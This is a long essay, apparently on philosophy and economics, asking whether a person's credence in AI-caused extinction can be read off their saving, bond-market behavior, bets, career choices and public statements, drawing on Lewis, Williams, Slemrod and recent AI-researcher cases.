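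The dated puzzle therefore leaves open only part of Karl's credence in AI catastrophe. Suppose the interpreter can establish that he gives a 3 percent chance to a catastrophe before 2100, but nothing about his credence in a later one. His credence that a catastrophe will ever happen could then be anything from 3 percent up. The puzzle would matter little for someone who thought the danger would either arrive or pass within thirty years.

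The date also depends on what counts as one of Karl's acts. Williams notes that if a man on a mountain starts an avalanche, and smashing the houses below is part of what he does, the bubble must include the houses. Similarly, if Karl sets up a trust and paying his great-granddaughter's school fees in 2110 is part of what he does, the bubble must extend to 2110.

### Natural contents

One response is to deny that there is anything outside the bubble to have beliefs about. Williams compares this to the philosophy of George Berkeley, who held that ordinary objects consist of ideas. Applied to time, this response would mean there is no real difference between humanity continuing after Karl's death and dying out soon after it. Few people would accept that to save a theory of belief.

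In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) instead adds a constraint on interpretation. He argues that some things and classes are better candidates than others for our words to refer to, because real similarities and differences mark their boundaries. The class of silver things is a better candidate than the class of green things, and both are far better than a random collection. A single object made up of the coffee in a cup, a nearby sparrow and a left shoe is a poor candidate, though it is still possible to refer to such an object, as Lewis does.

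Lewis was writing there about language, but he gave a similar answer for thought. Weatherson explains it in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. Suppose "grue" applies to the same things as "green", except for some objects that Karl could never have come across. All the emeralds Karl has seen are both green and grue. But he needs less evidence to reasonably believe that all emeralds are green than that they are all grue, so a charitable interpreter attributes the belief about green to him. On this reading, naturalness affects what Karl believes only by affecting what it is reasonable for him to believe.

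Weatherson also doubts that the relevant kind of naturalness is the one that matters in physics. Colors are not fundamental properties, but people generalize about them easily and reasonably. An interpreter therefore needs to know which generalizations Karl's evidence supports, and a list of fundamental properties won't provide that.

Believing that the world is normal for a few hundred miles and then stops is like believing that emeralds are grue. Both beliefs make an exception, without evidence, for cases that Karl hasn't observed. Lewis's constraint also counts against an interpretation on which Karl cares about everyone's survival until midnight on December 31, 2099, and not at all afterward.

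The constraint is much less effective if the boundary is Karl's own lifetime, or the lifetimes of people he knows. Many people's concerns fade at about that point, and such a boundary isn't gerrymandered. The constraint also allows Karl to have no view at all about the 22nd century, because then there is no unnatural content to rule out.

### Responsiveness to reasons

Williams now relies on a broader requirement. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021) summarizes a theory in which perceptions and intentions get their contents from their functions. Similarly, the metal strip in a thermostat represents a temperature because its function is to bend at that temperature. Beliefs and desires then have whatever contents make the person most rational, given those perceptions and intentions. The meanings of public words depend in turn on what people believe.

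In *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz distinguishes two senses of "rational". Structural rationality means having consistent beliefs and choosing suitable means to one's ends. Substantive rationality means responding to reasons. In Pautz's example, Sally, who has no language, dodges a rock. She might believe that the rock is coming toward her and want to avoid it. Or she might believe that it is moving away, want it to hit her, and think that stepping aside will magically bring it back. Both interpretations are coherent, but Sally can see the rock coming and has good reason to avoid pain, so the ordinary interpretation makes her more responsive to reasons.

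The same requirement rules out the bubble. Karl has met travelers and watched ships come in, so it would be unreasonable for him to conclude that the world ends a few hundred miles away. He also has good reason to believe that there will be a year 2101, so the dated interpretation is wrong if it leaves him with no view about that.

The drawback is that Williams has to treat facts about when beliefs and actions are justified as basic. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks explaining such facts in naturalistic terms would be a huge task, if it is possible at all. Pautz adds that Williams says less about reasons for desire than about reasons for belief, and suggests that experiences such as pleasure and pain might provide reasons for desire. Such experiences could explain why Sally has reason to avoid the rock, but Karl will never experience the 22nd century, so they wouldn't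 show that he has any reason to care about it.

Chalmers thinks that Williams doesn't need substantive rationality to solve the puzzle. Suppose Karl can perceive things up to 100 meters away. If his perceptions can represent two objects as one meter apart, and his thoughts can inherit that content, he can combine such distances to think about objects 200 meters away, outside the bubble. He could presumably think about the year 2150 similarly, by combining shorter periods he has lived through.

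Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that the puzzle may return at an earlier stage. A deviant relation could hold between exactly the same objects as "one meter apart" inside the bubble but different ones outside it. Whenever the ordinary relation has caused one of Karl's perceptions, the deviant one has held too. His perceptual system might therefore have the function of detecting either. Stretching the bubble to include all his ancestors' surroundings would make the two even harder to separate.

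If Chalmers is right, Karl can think about an AI catastrophe in 2150. But Chalmers's proposal is about what people can think about, and a person can think about something without having a definite credence in it. Chalmers also doubts that good inductive reasoning helps to determine what people believe. Someone who never learns from experience is only a little harder to imagine than someone with no morals, while someone who rejects the simplest deductive inferences is very hard to imagine. If he is right, a person could really believe in the bubble and simply be unreasonable.

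### Beliefs that need a language

Pautz (2021) argues that some beliefs require a public language. For example, no human without one could believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth, whatever they did or experienced. Pautz therefore suggests that people can believe things in two ways. Their simple beliefs are those that best make sense of their experiences and behavior, much as Williams thinks. They can hold more sophisticated beliefs just by accepting public-language sentences with the right meaning.

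Williams replies that language improves our memory and reasoning but is not the source of these contents. A shepherd without language might remember each sheep entering a pen and close the gate after the eleventh. With a vastly better memory, he could do the same for millions.

A belief about human extinction by AI surely counts as sophisticated. On Pautz's view, Karl could have it by accepting the sentence "AI might kill everyone". The bubble interpretation would then fail if "everyone" has its usual meaning in the language he shares with others. But we would still need an account of what gives "everyone" that meaning. Pautz himself asks how Williams could show that "plus" means addition and not something like quaddition.

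The proposal could help determine Karl's credence itself if he is disposed to accept "the chance is about 20 percent" and to reject "the chance is about 2 percent". If he accepts only "there is some chance", both credences remain possible.

### Choosing between 2 percent and 20

None of these replies was designed to decide between two sensible interpretations. Karl might consider the 22nd-century catastrophe 2 percent likely and very bad, or 20 percent likely and a tenth as bad. Naturalness still favors neither interpretation, and both have Karl believing in distant countries and future years. Causal decision theory doesn't help either, since the higher credence and the smaller loss cancel out, as they did with his donations.

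This kind of tie would not have alarmed Lewis. In *Putnam's Paradox*, he distinguishes radical indeterminacy from moderate indeterminacy, in which the rival interpretations have much in common, and he thinks nobody should deny that the moderate kind exists. In his example, a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes. If two suspects fit the detective's description imperfectly but equally well, the name refers equally to both.

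Williams's requirement might settle which credence a person has if the evidence supported one over the other. Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, argue that this appeal to evidence leads to a dilemma. Suppose first that the same evidence can justify different credences. Imagine two versions of Karl who have each seen a few green emeralds and are looking for another in a quarry. One is fairly sure it will be green, and looks for it because he loves green emeralds. The other is less sure, and looks for it partly because he would also love a blue one. They could have the same evidence, desires and dispositions to act, so nothing Williams allows would explain why their credences differ.

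Suppose the evidence justifies exactly one credence, 7 percent. The most rational interpretation then gives Karl that credence, along with whatever desires make sense of his actions. But the same procedure would make almost everyone's beliefs perfectly reasonable, and people do misjudge evidence. Lewis can avoid this result because, as Elliott explains, Lewis required only near-enough rationality. That allows Karl to have misjudged the articles he read about AI, so his credence could again be 2 or 20 percent.

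Facts about Karl's brain might not break the tie. Pautz thinks that if two people had the same experiences, inner speech and dispositions, a hidden difference in how their brains worked could not give them different beliefs. Williams disagrees, because he thinks a machine that produced all of Sally's behavior from a lookup table would have no beliefs. But in his revised theory, a person's inner organization determines only which interpretations are candidates, and the correct one is still the candidate that makes the person most rational. It would still help break the tie if Karl's brain recorded confidence about AI in the same way as confidence about rain.

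Williams's theory might favor one of the credences for a different reason. He holds that a perfectly rational person would respond to moral reasons as well as evidence. Buchanan and Dogramaci chose emeralds partly because they have no moral significance, whereas everyone being killed has a great deal. If we interpret Karl as giving the catastrophe 20 percent rather than 2 percent, we must also interpret him as minding it only a tenth as much, which makes him seem less responsive to moral reasons. Other things being equal, Williams should therefore prefer 2 percent.

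If the evidence supports 20 percent, however, the interpretation that gives the person better values also gives them a less reasonable belief. Buchanan and Dogramaci note that Lewis, Williams and Pautz have not said how to weigh reasonable belief against reasonable action and desire, and Buchanan and Dogramaci are willing to call such cases indeterminate. Chalmers would not count the moral difference, because people without morals are easy to imagine and to interpret.

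## The household that keeps saving and the investors who buy long bonds

Saving for retirement is one of the few ordinary decisions that should depend on a person's credence in AI catastrophe. The higher Martin's credence that everyone will be dead by the time he is 65, the less reason he has to save at 45. Nearly every household makes a decision like this, and lenders and borrowers in the bond market make similar decisions about much larger sums.

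### Impatience and the chance of extinction

Suppose Martin can earn 4 percent a year on his savings after inflation, and saves just enough that his spending grows by 1 percent a year. If he spent one dollar less this year, he would have $1.04 more to spend next year. He may value next year's spending less simply because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. He may also value it less because he doubts that anyone will be alive to enjoy it.

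Let b be the weight he gives to a pleasure next year compared with the same pleasure now, and let s be his credence that humanity will survive the year. If his plan is the best one for him, saving one more dollar makes him neither better nor worse off, so

u′(this year) = b × s × 1.04 × u′(next year)

where u′ is the value to him of an extra dollar of spending. Suppose that this value is inversely proportional to how much he spends, so that it will be about 1 percent lower next year. Then b × s equals 1.01/1.04, or about 0.97.

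An interpreter can learn this product from Martin's saving but can't learn b or s separately. When the percentages are small, multiplying the weights is nearly the same as adding the percentages, so his pure time preference and the yearly chance he assigns to extinction add up to a total impatience of 3 percent a year. Many ways of splitting that 3 percent between the two fit his saving equally well.

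| Yearly chance of extinction | Pure time preference | Credence in extinction within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.04% | 2.96% | 1% |
| 1.4% | 1.6% | 30% |
| 3% | 0% | 53% |

So even if Ruth saves exactly as Martin does, her credence in extinction within 25 years can be 1 percent and his 30 percent. He would just have to be more patient than she is.

Unless Martin cares more about later pleasures than earlier ones, his saving implies that he puts the yearly chance of extinction at no more than 3 percent. His credence in extinction within 25 years is therefore at most 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53 percent, and within five years at most 14 percent. Some of the 3 percent may reflect his chance of dying of ordinary causes, which would lower both limits.

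These limits depend on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as he gets richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth of spending, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues include both pure time preference and the chance of extinction in ρ. The calculation for Martin assumed σ is 1. Economists usually put it between 0.2 and 2. If Martin's σ is 2, his total impatience is 3.5 percent and the 25-year limit rises to 59 percent. If it is 0.5, his total impatience is 2 percent and the limit falls to 40 percent.

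An interpreter could try to measure Martin's patience separately, using how he saved before he had heard of AI risk. Suppose his saving in 2015 implied a total impatience of 2 percent. If nothing else has changed, the extra 1 percent today is the yearly chance he gives extinction, and his 25-year credence is about 22 percent. But he is also older now, and he may have had children or lost a parent, any of which could change how he feels about waiting.

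The timing of his spending might help too. If Martin thought that AI would either kill everyone in the 2030s or turn out to be safe, he would have a reason to favor spending in 2029 over 2041, but no such reason to favor 2041 over 2060. Ordinary impatience doesn't usually jump in one decade. An interpreter who knew all of Martin's dispositions could look for the jump, but an ordinary pension gives Martin no opportunity to show it.

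### Why a pessimist may keep saving

Martin could really expect extinction and still pay into a pension, though people sometimes say nobody would. His savings matter only if he survives, and if he does, he will want them as much as anyone else. A losing card player does something similar when she plays for the few cards that could still save her.

Suppose Martin has 100 units to divide between now and retirement, earns no interest and has no pure time preference. If σ is 1, he should save 50 units if he is sure of surviving, 49.7 if his credence in catastrophe before retirement is 1 percent, 41 if it is 30 percent, and 33 if it is 50 percent. If σ is 0.5, so that he is less willing to risk a poor old age, he should save 41 units at a credence of 50 percent. An interpreter who saw him save 41 units would therefore have to know σ to decide between 30 and 50 percent.

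Real households seldom calculate like this. A worker whose employer enrolled her in a pension plan in 2012 may not have thought about her contributions since. Folk psychology, as Lewis understood it, allows for such neglect. Her contributions are weaker evidence of her credence than they would be if she reconsidered them every January.

We can infer more about Martin's credence in catastrophe if he stops saving altogether. Suppose σ is 1 and he expects a state pension worth 50 units, half of his present income. He should save nothing once his credence reaches 50 percent. If his employer added a dollar for every dollar he saved, he should keep saving until his credence reached 75 percent.

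At least one prominent pessimist has stopped saving for retirement. Esposito (2026), in *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*, reports that Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who once worked at Google, puts the odds of AI ending humanity above 50 percent and no longer contributes to his 401(k), an American retirement account. According to Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, he has added nothing to it in a decade. Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, attributes the decision to certainty of an AI apocalypse, which is much stronger than "above 50 percent". We couldn't tell from his contributions which description is better, because either 55 percent or 99 percent could be reason enough to stop. Unlike steady saving, which puts an upper limit on a person's credence, refusing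 to save puts a lower limit on it, and only if we know what else the person could live on in old age.

Many people worry about how AI will affect their retirement, but most of these worries have nothing to do with extinction. *Why Gen Z's wealth-building future could be threatened by AI* (Cameron 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents to an October 2026 survey by the pension provider TIAA considered AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans. Among Gen Z the figure was 51 percent, and Fore (2026), in *Gen Z is already the most anxious generation about AI*, says they fear ending up with a smaller nest egg. A July survey by the financial company Thrivent also found younger people worried about losing work to AI (Cohen 2026, *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds*).

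Somebody who expects AI to take her job has a reason to save more, but somebody who expects it to make everyone rich has a reason to save less, and so does somebody who expects it to kill everyone. If we learned only that a person had changed her pension contributions because of AI, we wouldn't know which of these she believed. Decisions about children are no easier to interpret. One couple who expected extinction within twenty years might decide against having a baby, while another might have one right away instead of waiting until they could afford a bigger house.

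### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

Economists studied a similar question during the Cold War. Joel Slemrod suggested that the threat of nuclear war made Americans less willing to put off spending. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of postwar US saving. He took these from opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when its editors think the danger has grown. Saving tended to be lower when the threat seemed greater. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), he compared 19 industrialized countries and found that those with more fear of war tended to save less.

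Comparisons like these can easily mislead because inflation, taxes and public pensions also affect saving, and they vary between countries and decades. Americans had an unusually high expectation of nuclear war and an unusually low savings rate, but they differed from other people in many other ways. The grant summary posted on Grantome for a later survey describes the earlier evidence as supportive but not conclusive.

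In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) surveyed Americans by telephone in April and October 1990 about their saving and their fear of nuclear war. They analyzed 431 people's answers on whether they were saving or running savings down, how their saving had changed, and how much they planned to save compared with what they were saving already. People who reported more fear of nuclear war scored lower on all three measures, even after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues mistakenly report that more fearful people saved more.

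Russett and Slemrod also cite Gallup polls on the risk of a world war. At the end of 1983, 52 percent of Americans put the chance of one within ten years at 50 percent or higher, and by 1989 only 29 percent did. A 50 percent chance over ten years is about 6.7 percent a year. Someone who meant that number literally and expected a war to make their savings worthless would have needed a return of almost 7 percent a year after inflation to keep their spending constant, even with no pure time preference. Perhaps some people did discount the future that heavily. Others may have expected to survive the war and need their savings, or may have said 50 percent to mean that they didn't know.

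On Lewis's view, if fear of a catastrophe typically makes people save less, a person's reluctance to save is some evidence of that fear. But Russett and Slemrod had to ask people how likely they thought war was before comparing the answers with how much those people saved. Their survey doesn't show how to work out a person's credence from saving alone, and plenty of people with the same fear presumably saved different amounts.

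The effect of expecting an early death is easier to establish, because researchers can compare people who learned different things about their prospects. Chow and colleagues review several such studies:

- Baranov and Kohler found that people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy.
- Ciancio and colleagues corrected the beliefs of people in Malawi who were too pessimistic about their own survival. Those people then invested more in crops and livestock.
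- Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

The experiment by Ciancio and colleagues is especially relevant because it changed what people believed without changing how long they were likely to live. But all these people were thinking about their own deaths. A farmer who expects to die young may still want to leave cattle to his daughter, whereas extinction would kill her too. An interpreter might therefore learn more about a parent's credence in extinction from saving for children than from saving for old age, if the interpreter also knew how much the parent cared about leaving them money.

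### Interest rates, growth and doom

If many people want to save less or borrow more, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract the same amount of savings. Chow and colleagues conclude that long-term interest rates would rise if many people expected extinction. Rates would also rise if many people expected very fast economic growth, because people who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save for then.

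Under the Ramsey rule, optimists who expect AI to speed up growth and pessimists who expect it to cause extinction both push the interest rate up. With ρ at 1 percent, σ at 1 and growth of 1 percent a year, the rate after inflation is 2 percent. It would be 31 percent if AI raised growth to 30 percent, or if growth stayed at 1 percent and the yearly chance of extinction were 29 percent. A rate of 5 percent could mean that investors expect 4 percent growth and no extinction, or 1 percent growth and a 3 percent yearly chance of extinction.

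When Chow and colleagues first published the argument, as a blog post, interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They took this to mean that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve officials have also debated what AI will do to interest rates.

The argument works only if growth expectations affect interest rates. Chow and colleagues tested this using forecasters' expectations for as many as 89 countries and bonds whose payments rise with inflation. On average, when expected growth rose by one percentage point, the inflation-adjusted interest rate rose by about half a point. But in all but two of their comparisons, expected growth accounted for 10 percent or less of the variation in rates. Rates also depend on the average age of the population, demand for safe investments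 and much else, so a low rate is only weak evidence about any one expectation.

Several economists doubt that faster growth has to raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI keeps producing new kinds of goods, people might want an extra dollar in 2045 just as much as they do now, however rich they are. Chow and colleagues accept this possibility, but note that the prospect of extinction would still raise rates. This might even help an interpreter, because a high rate would then be clearer evidence that people fear extinction.

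But people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor may save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. The economist Caleb Maresca has produced models with very different results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete to own the wealth that will give them control of future AI labor, and interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent. In a later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero, because workers who fear for their wages and can't invest in risky assets save as much as they can. According to Blockworks, Maresca thinks the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If so, an interest rate anywhere between zero and 16 percent could be compatible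 with investors who fully expect transformative AI.

### Bond yields around AI releases

We can't learn much about AI from the level of interest rates, because it has too many causes, but we might learn more from how rates change just after news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined the yields on US government bonds, the annual return a buyer gets at the current price. Their 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

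Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. To check whether this could be a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of different bonds tested, they put the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance at about 4 percent for the 15 trading days on either side of a release and about 13 percent for 30 trading days on either side, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker.

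They also divided the 30 releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The forecasters' median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, whereas we would expect them to rise if investors had reacted to those releases by expecting more growth or a greater risk of extinction. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), also found that yields fell around releases of models whose developers kept them private and rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

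Andrews and Farboodi work out what investors would have to believe in a simple economy where everyone shares the same expectations. The average release would have lowered expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or done some of each. An extreme outcome could be extinction or a world where everyone can have whatever they want. An extra dollar is worthless in both, so bond prices can't be used to tell them apart.

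Over 30 releases, the fall in the yearly probability would add up to 2.93 points, so the probability must have started at least that high. On this reading, investors in late 2022 must have thought there was a better than even chance of either extinction or unlimited plenty within 25 years. Andrews and Farboodi themselves consider the estimates surprisingly large and the assumptions behind them implausible.

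Bond prices provide some direct evidence that changes in investors' credence in extinction can't fully explain their reaction to the AI releases. Consider two government bonds that mature in 2045, one paying a fixed number of dollars and the other adjusted for inflation. If investors raised their credence in extinction before 2045 from zero to 10 percent, both bonds would lose 10 percent of their value, and the ratio between their prices would stay the same. Around the releases, the ratio did change for longer-term bonds, so investors must have revised their views about something other than extinction and unlimited plenty, such as inflation.

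Other explanations don't require anyone to expect slower growth. AI might enrich people who save most of what they earn, and so increase the demand for bonds. It might make the US government better able to pay its debts, although the cost of insuring against a government default hardly moved around the releases. In Maresca's later model, it might frighten the people who buy safe bonds while making others richer. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data, but that investors do seem to take transformative AI seriously. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" when it introduced an earlier version of the same result, based on releases in 2023 and 2024.

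### Whose credence is it?

An interest rate that implied a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction wouldn't show that anybody had that credence, even if we knew that growth, inflation and everything else were constant.

Imagine an economy with two groups of people who currently spend the same total amount. Everyone has a σ of 1 and a pure time preference of 1 percent a year. One group thinks extinction is impossible, and the other gives it a 4 percent chance every year. The interest rate depends on the average impatience of the two groups, weighted by their spending, so it is the same as if everyone gave extinction a 2 percent chance every year, even though nobody in the economy believes that.

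The chance of extinction implied by the interest rate would also change over time, even if nobody changed their opinion. The pessimists spend more of their wealth early, so after 25 years their spending would be 37 percent of the optimists'. The interest rate would then imply a yearly chance of about 1.1 percent. An economist who took the rate as a measure of opinion would wrongly conclude that fear of extinction had fallen by almost half.

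Many purchases of long bonds don't depend on the buyer's credence in AI catastrophe. A pension fund that owes its members fixed payments in 2056 can buy bonds that mature that year. If everyone is dead by then, the bonds won't pay out, but the fund will have no members left to pay, so its manager has the same reason to buy them whether her credence is 1 percent or 30 percent. A trader who plans to sell a 30-year bond on Thursday cares about what other traders will pay for it that day, so he could buy it even if he were nearly certain that humanity won't last 30 years.

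Bond traders' choices leave their credences about as undetermined as Martin's, even though traders seemed the obvious people for his interpreter to study. This matters to an interpretivist who hopes that markets will settle what an individual's behavior does not.

### Short the market

The economist Tyler Cowen, who publicized the interest-rate argument in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), has challenged individuals more bluntly, asking why they aren't short the market if they really expect AI to kill everyone. Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return to the lender, which makes money if the price has fallen. On this view, pessimists who don't bet against the market either don't believe what they say or haven't thought through what follows from it.

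But shorting pays only if prices fall while there is still time to spend the money. If AI killed everyone without warning, share prices might be at a record high when it happened. A pessimist can therefore expect to profit from shorting only if they also believe that other investors will take fright well before then.

Suppose Martin considers shorting $1,000 worth of shares for a year. He thinks they will halve in value if investors panic about extinction and otherwise rise by 7 percent, so he would gain $500 in a panic and lose $70 without one. If he doesn't mind the risk, he should short them only if he thinks the chance of a panic this year is above about 12 percent, and refusing would show that he thinks it is lower. He could still have a credence of 30 percent, or even 90 percent, that AI will kill everyone by 2050.

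Shares are also a poor way to bet on doom because AI may make companies very profitable first. Chow and colleagues think that even the prospect of rapid growth has an unclear effect on share prices, since it would raise both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to value them. Shorting long bonds would be a better bet. At an interest rate of 2 percent after inflation, a bond that pays a dollar's worth of goods in 30 years costs 55 cents. If the rate rose to 5 percent, the price would fall to 23 cents, and anyone who had shorted the bond would make a large profit. But the rate might not rise in time. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why the growth that Silicon Valley expected had not shown up in interest rates.

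Cowen's challenge is stronger against someone who makes a narrower prediction. If Martin said that everyone would see the danger by next summer and that markets would collapse, his failure to short anything would need explaining. He could say that he had no savings to risk, or that he wouldn't enjoy being rich for the last few months of his life. These are good reasons, but an interpreter who accepts them has to expect the rest of Martin's behavior to fit them. If he has $50,000 in the bank and is planning an expensive last holiday, neither reason would be very convincing.

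### A bet paid in advance

Because winnings are worthless after extinction, anyone who bets on it has to be paid in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. In return, Yudkowsky agreed to pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

Apart from the subject, this is a 13-year loan at about 5.5 percent a year after inflation. If b is the weight that Yudkowsky gave to a dollar in 2030 compared with a dollar in 2017, and s was his credence that the world would survive until then, the loan was worth taking for the money if

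100 > 200 × b × s

If he had no pure time preference and no special need for cash, b would be 1 and his credence in catastrophe before 2030 would have to be above 50 percent. If he discounted future dollars by 4 percent a year, b would be about 0.6 and a credence above 17 percent would be enough. If he was so short of cash in 2017 that a dollar was worth more than twice as much to him then as it would be in 2030, the loan would have made sense even if he thought AI was completely safe.

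If the world ended, he wouldn't have to repay a bank loan either. So if a bank would have lent him $100 at 3 percent after inflation, he had no financial reason to pay Caplan 5.5 percent, however sure he was of doom. Since the sum was so small, he may just have wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said.

Caplan's side of the bet is even less informative. If he was going to invest the $100 anyway, his alternative was something like a government bond, which, like Yudkowsky's promise, would pay him only if the world survived. He should have preferred the higher return at any credence in catastrophe short of certainty, as long as he trusted Yudkowsky to pay.

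Larger stakes would make the gesture less important. If Yudkowsky had wanted to borrow $100,000 on the same terms, we could be fairly sure that he cared about the money. But people borrow sums like that for many reasons. A couple who take out a 30-year mortgage also get cash now and owe nothing if humanity dies out before the last payment, but nobody concludes from this that they expect extinction.

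## The researcher who says 20 percent and goes on working

We can't tell from a couple's mortgage whether they expect extinction, but they could tell us. Several people who build AI have said what they expect. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a grant-making organization for a company that develops some of the most capable AI models. He wrote that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic could play an important role in that. He took the job anyway, to help design the character of the company's model, Claude.

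An interpreter who considered only the researcher's choice of employer could assign him almost any credence in AI catastrophe. If the interpreter also considers his statement that the risk is 20 percent, a credence of 1 percent is hard to defend. The degree to which such a researcher's credence is indeterminate may therefore depend on how much weight an interpreter should give to speech.

### What people at the AI companies said and did

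Carlsmith thought that the job might be his best way to help, and that the world was better off with Anthropic than without it. He thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The only viable justification for trying, in his view, was that somebody else might do it anyway. He also supported global restraint on building it until people understood much better how to do so safely.

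In September 2026 two of his colleagues gave similar warnings but acted differently. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. TechSpot quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he previously worked, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade".

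Nothing either man said suggests that Coxon, who left, had a higher credence in catastrophe than the man who stayed. A reporter interviewed on TPT explained that Coxon had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, but concluded within months that competition and the race with China prevented any company from developing AI safely. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. That question is about what a researcher inside a company can achieve, and two people with the same credence in catastrophe could answer it differently.

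Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith had all signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). On July 28 the letter had 1,134 signatories, 533 of them from Anthropic, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

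Seventy signatories added comments, and their reasons vary widely in ways an interpreter couldn't learn from the signatures alone. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely, but the risk of catastrophic ones was high enough to take seriously. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that an attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, and signed because he would rather somebody planned such an attempt carefully than improvised it in a crisis.

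Gifts are no easier to interpret. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee describes a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, the most the company will match. The company adds three dollars to each dollar that early employees give, so a gift makes sense even for someone who values a dollar in the charity's hands at just over 25 cents of their own money. The charity also doesn't have to be related to AI. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, and said he was weighing his freedom, security and family as well as what he could donate.

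### Three credences for each act

Consider an invented researcher, Helen, who works at an AI company and says there is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. Her job is worth 10 units more to her than the next best one. Let L be the number of units she would lose from extinction. Working at the company is the better choice if

10 > L × (chance of catastrophe if she works there − chance if she doesn't)

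Only the difference between the two chances matters, so her choice is reasonable on each of these interpretations:

- Her credence is 1 percent and L is 1,000,000. She thinks her work raises the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, which is an expected loss of 1 unit.
- Her credence is 20 percent and L is 1,000,000. She thinks her work lowers the chance by one in 100,000, because somebody less careful would otherwise have her job. That is worth another 10 units to her.
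- Her credence is 60 percent and L is 1,000, because she cares mainly about her own life and the lives of people she knows. She thinks her work raises the chance by one in a thousand, which is again an expected loss of 1 unit.

An interpreter can do the same with other actions of worried people. Each entry below describes what Helen might want and expect if she had the credence at the top of its column.

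| Act | 1 percent | 20 percent | 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the company | She hates taking part in any gamble with other people's lives | She cares most about survival and thinks a public resignation will help more than her research | She thinks nothing will help and wants more time with her family |
| Signing the letter | She cares most about jobs and wants society to have time to adapt | She cares most about survival and thinks the tools would lower the risk | She doubts the letter will work, but signing costs her almost nothing |
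| Giving money to AI safety | She finds extinction so terrible that a small cut in a small risk is worth the price | She minds extinction a twentieth as much and expects the gift to remove the same share of the risk | She has little hope for the gift, but doesn't expect to need the money in old age |
| Protesting outside the company | She resents a private company imposing any risk on the public | She thinks protests could lead to regulation and values that above her career | She expects the protest to fail, but would be ashamed to stay at home |

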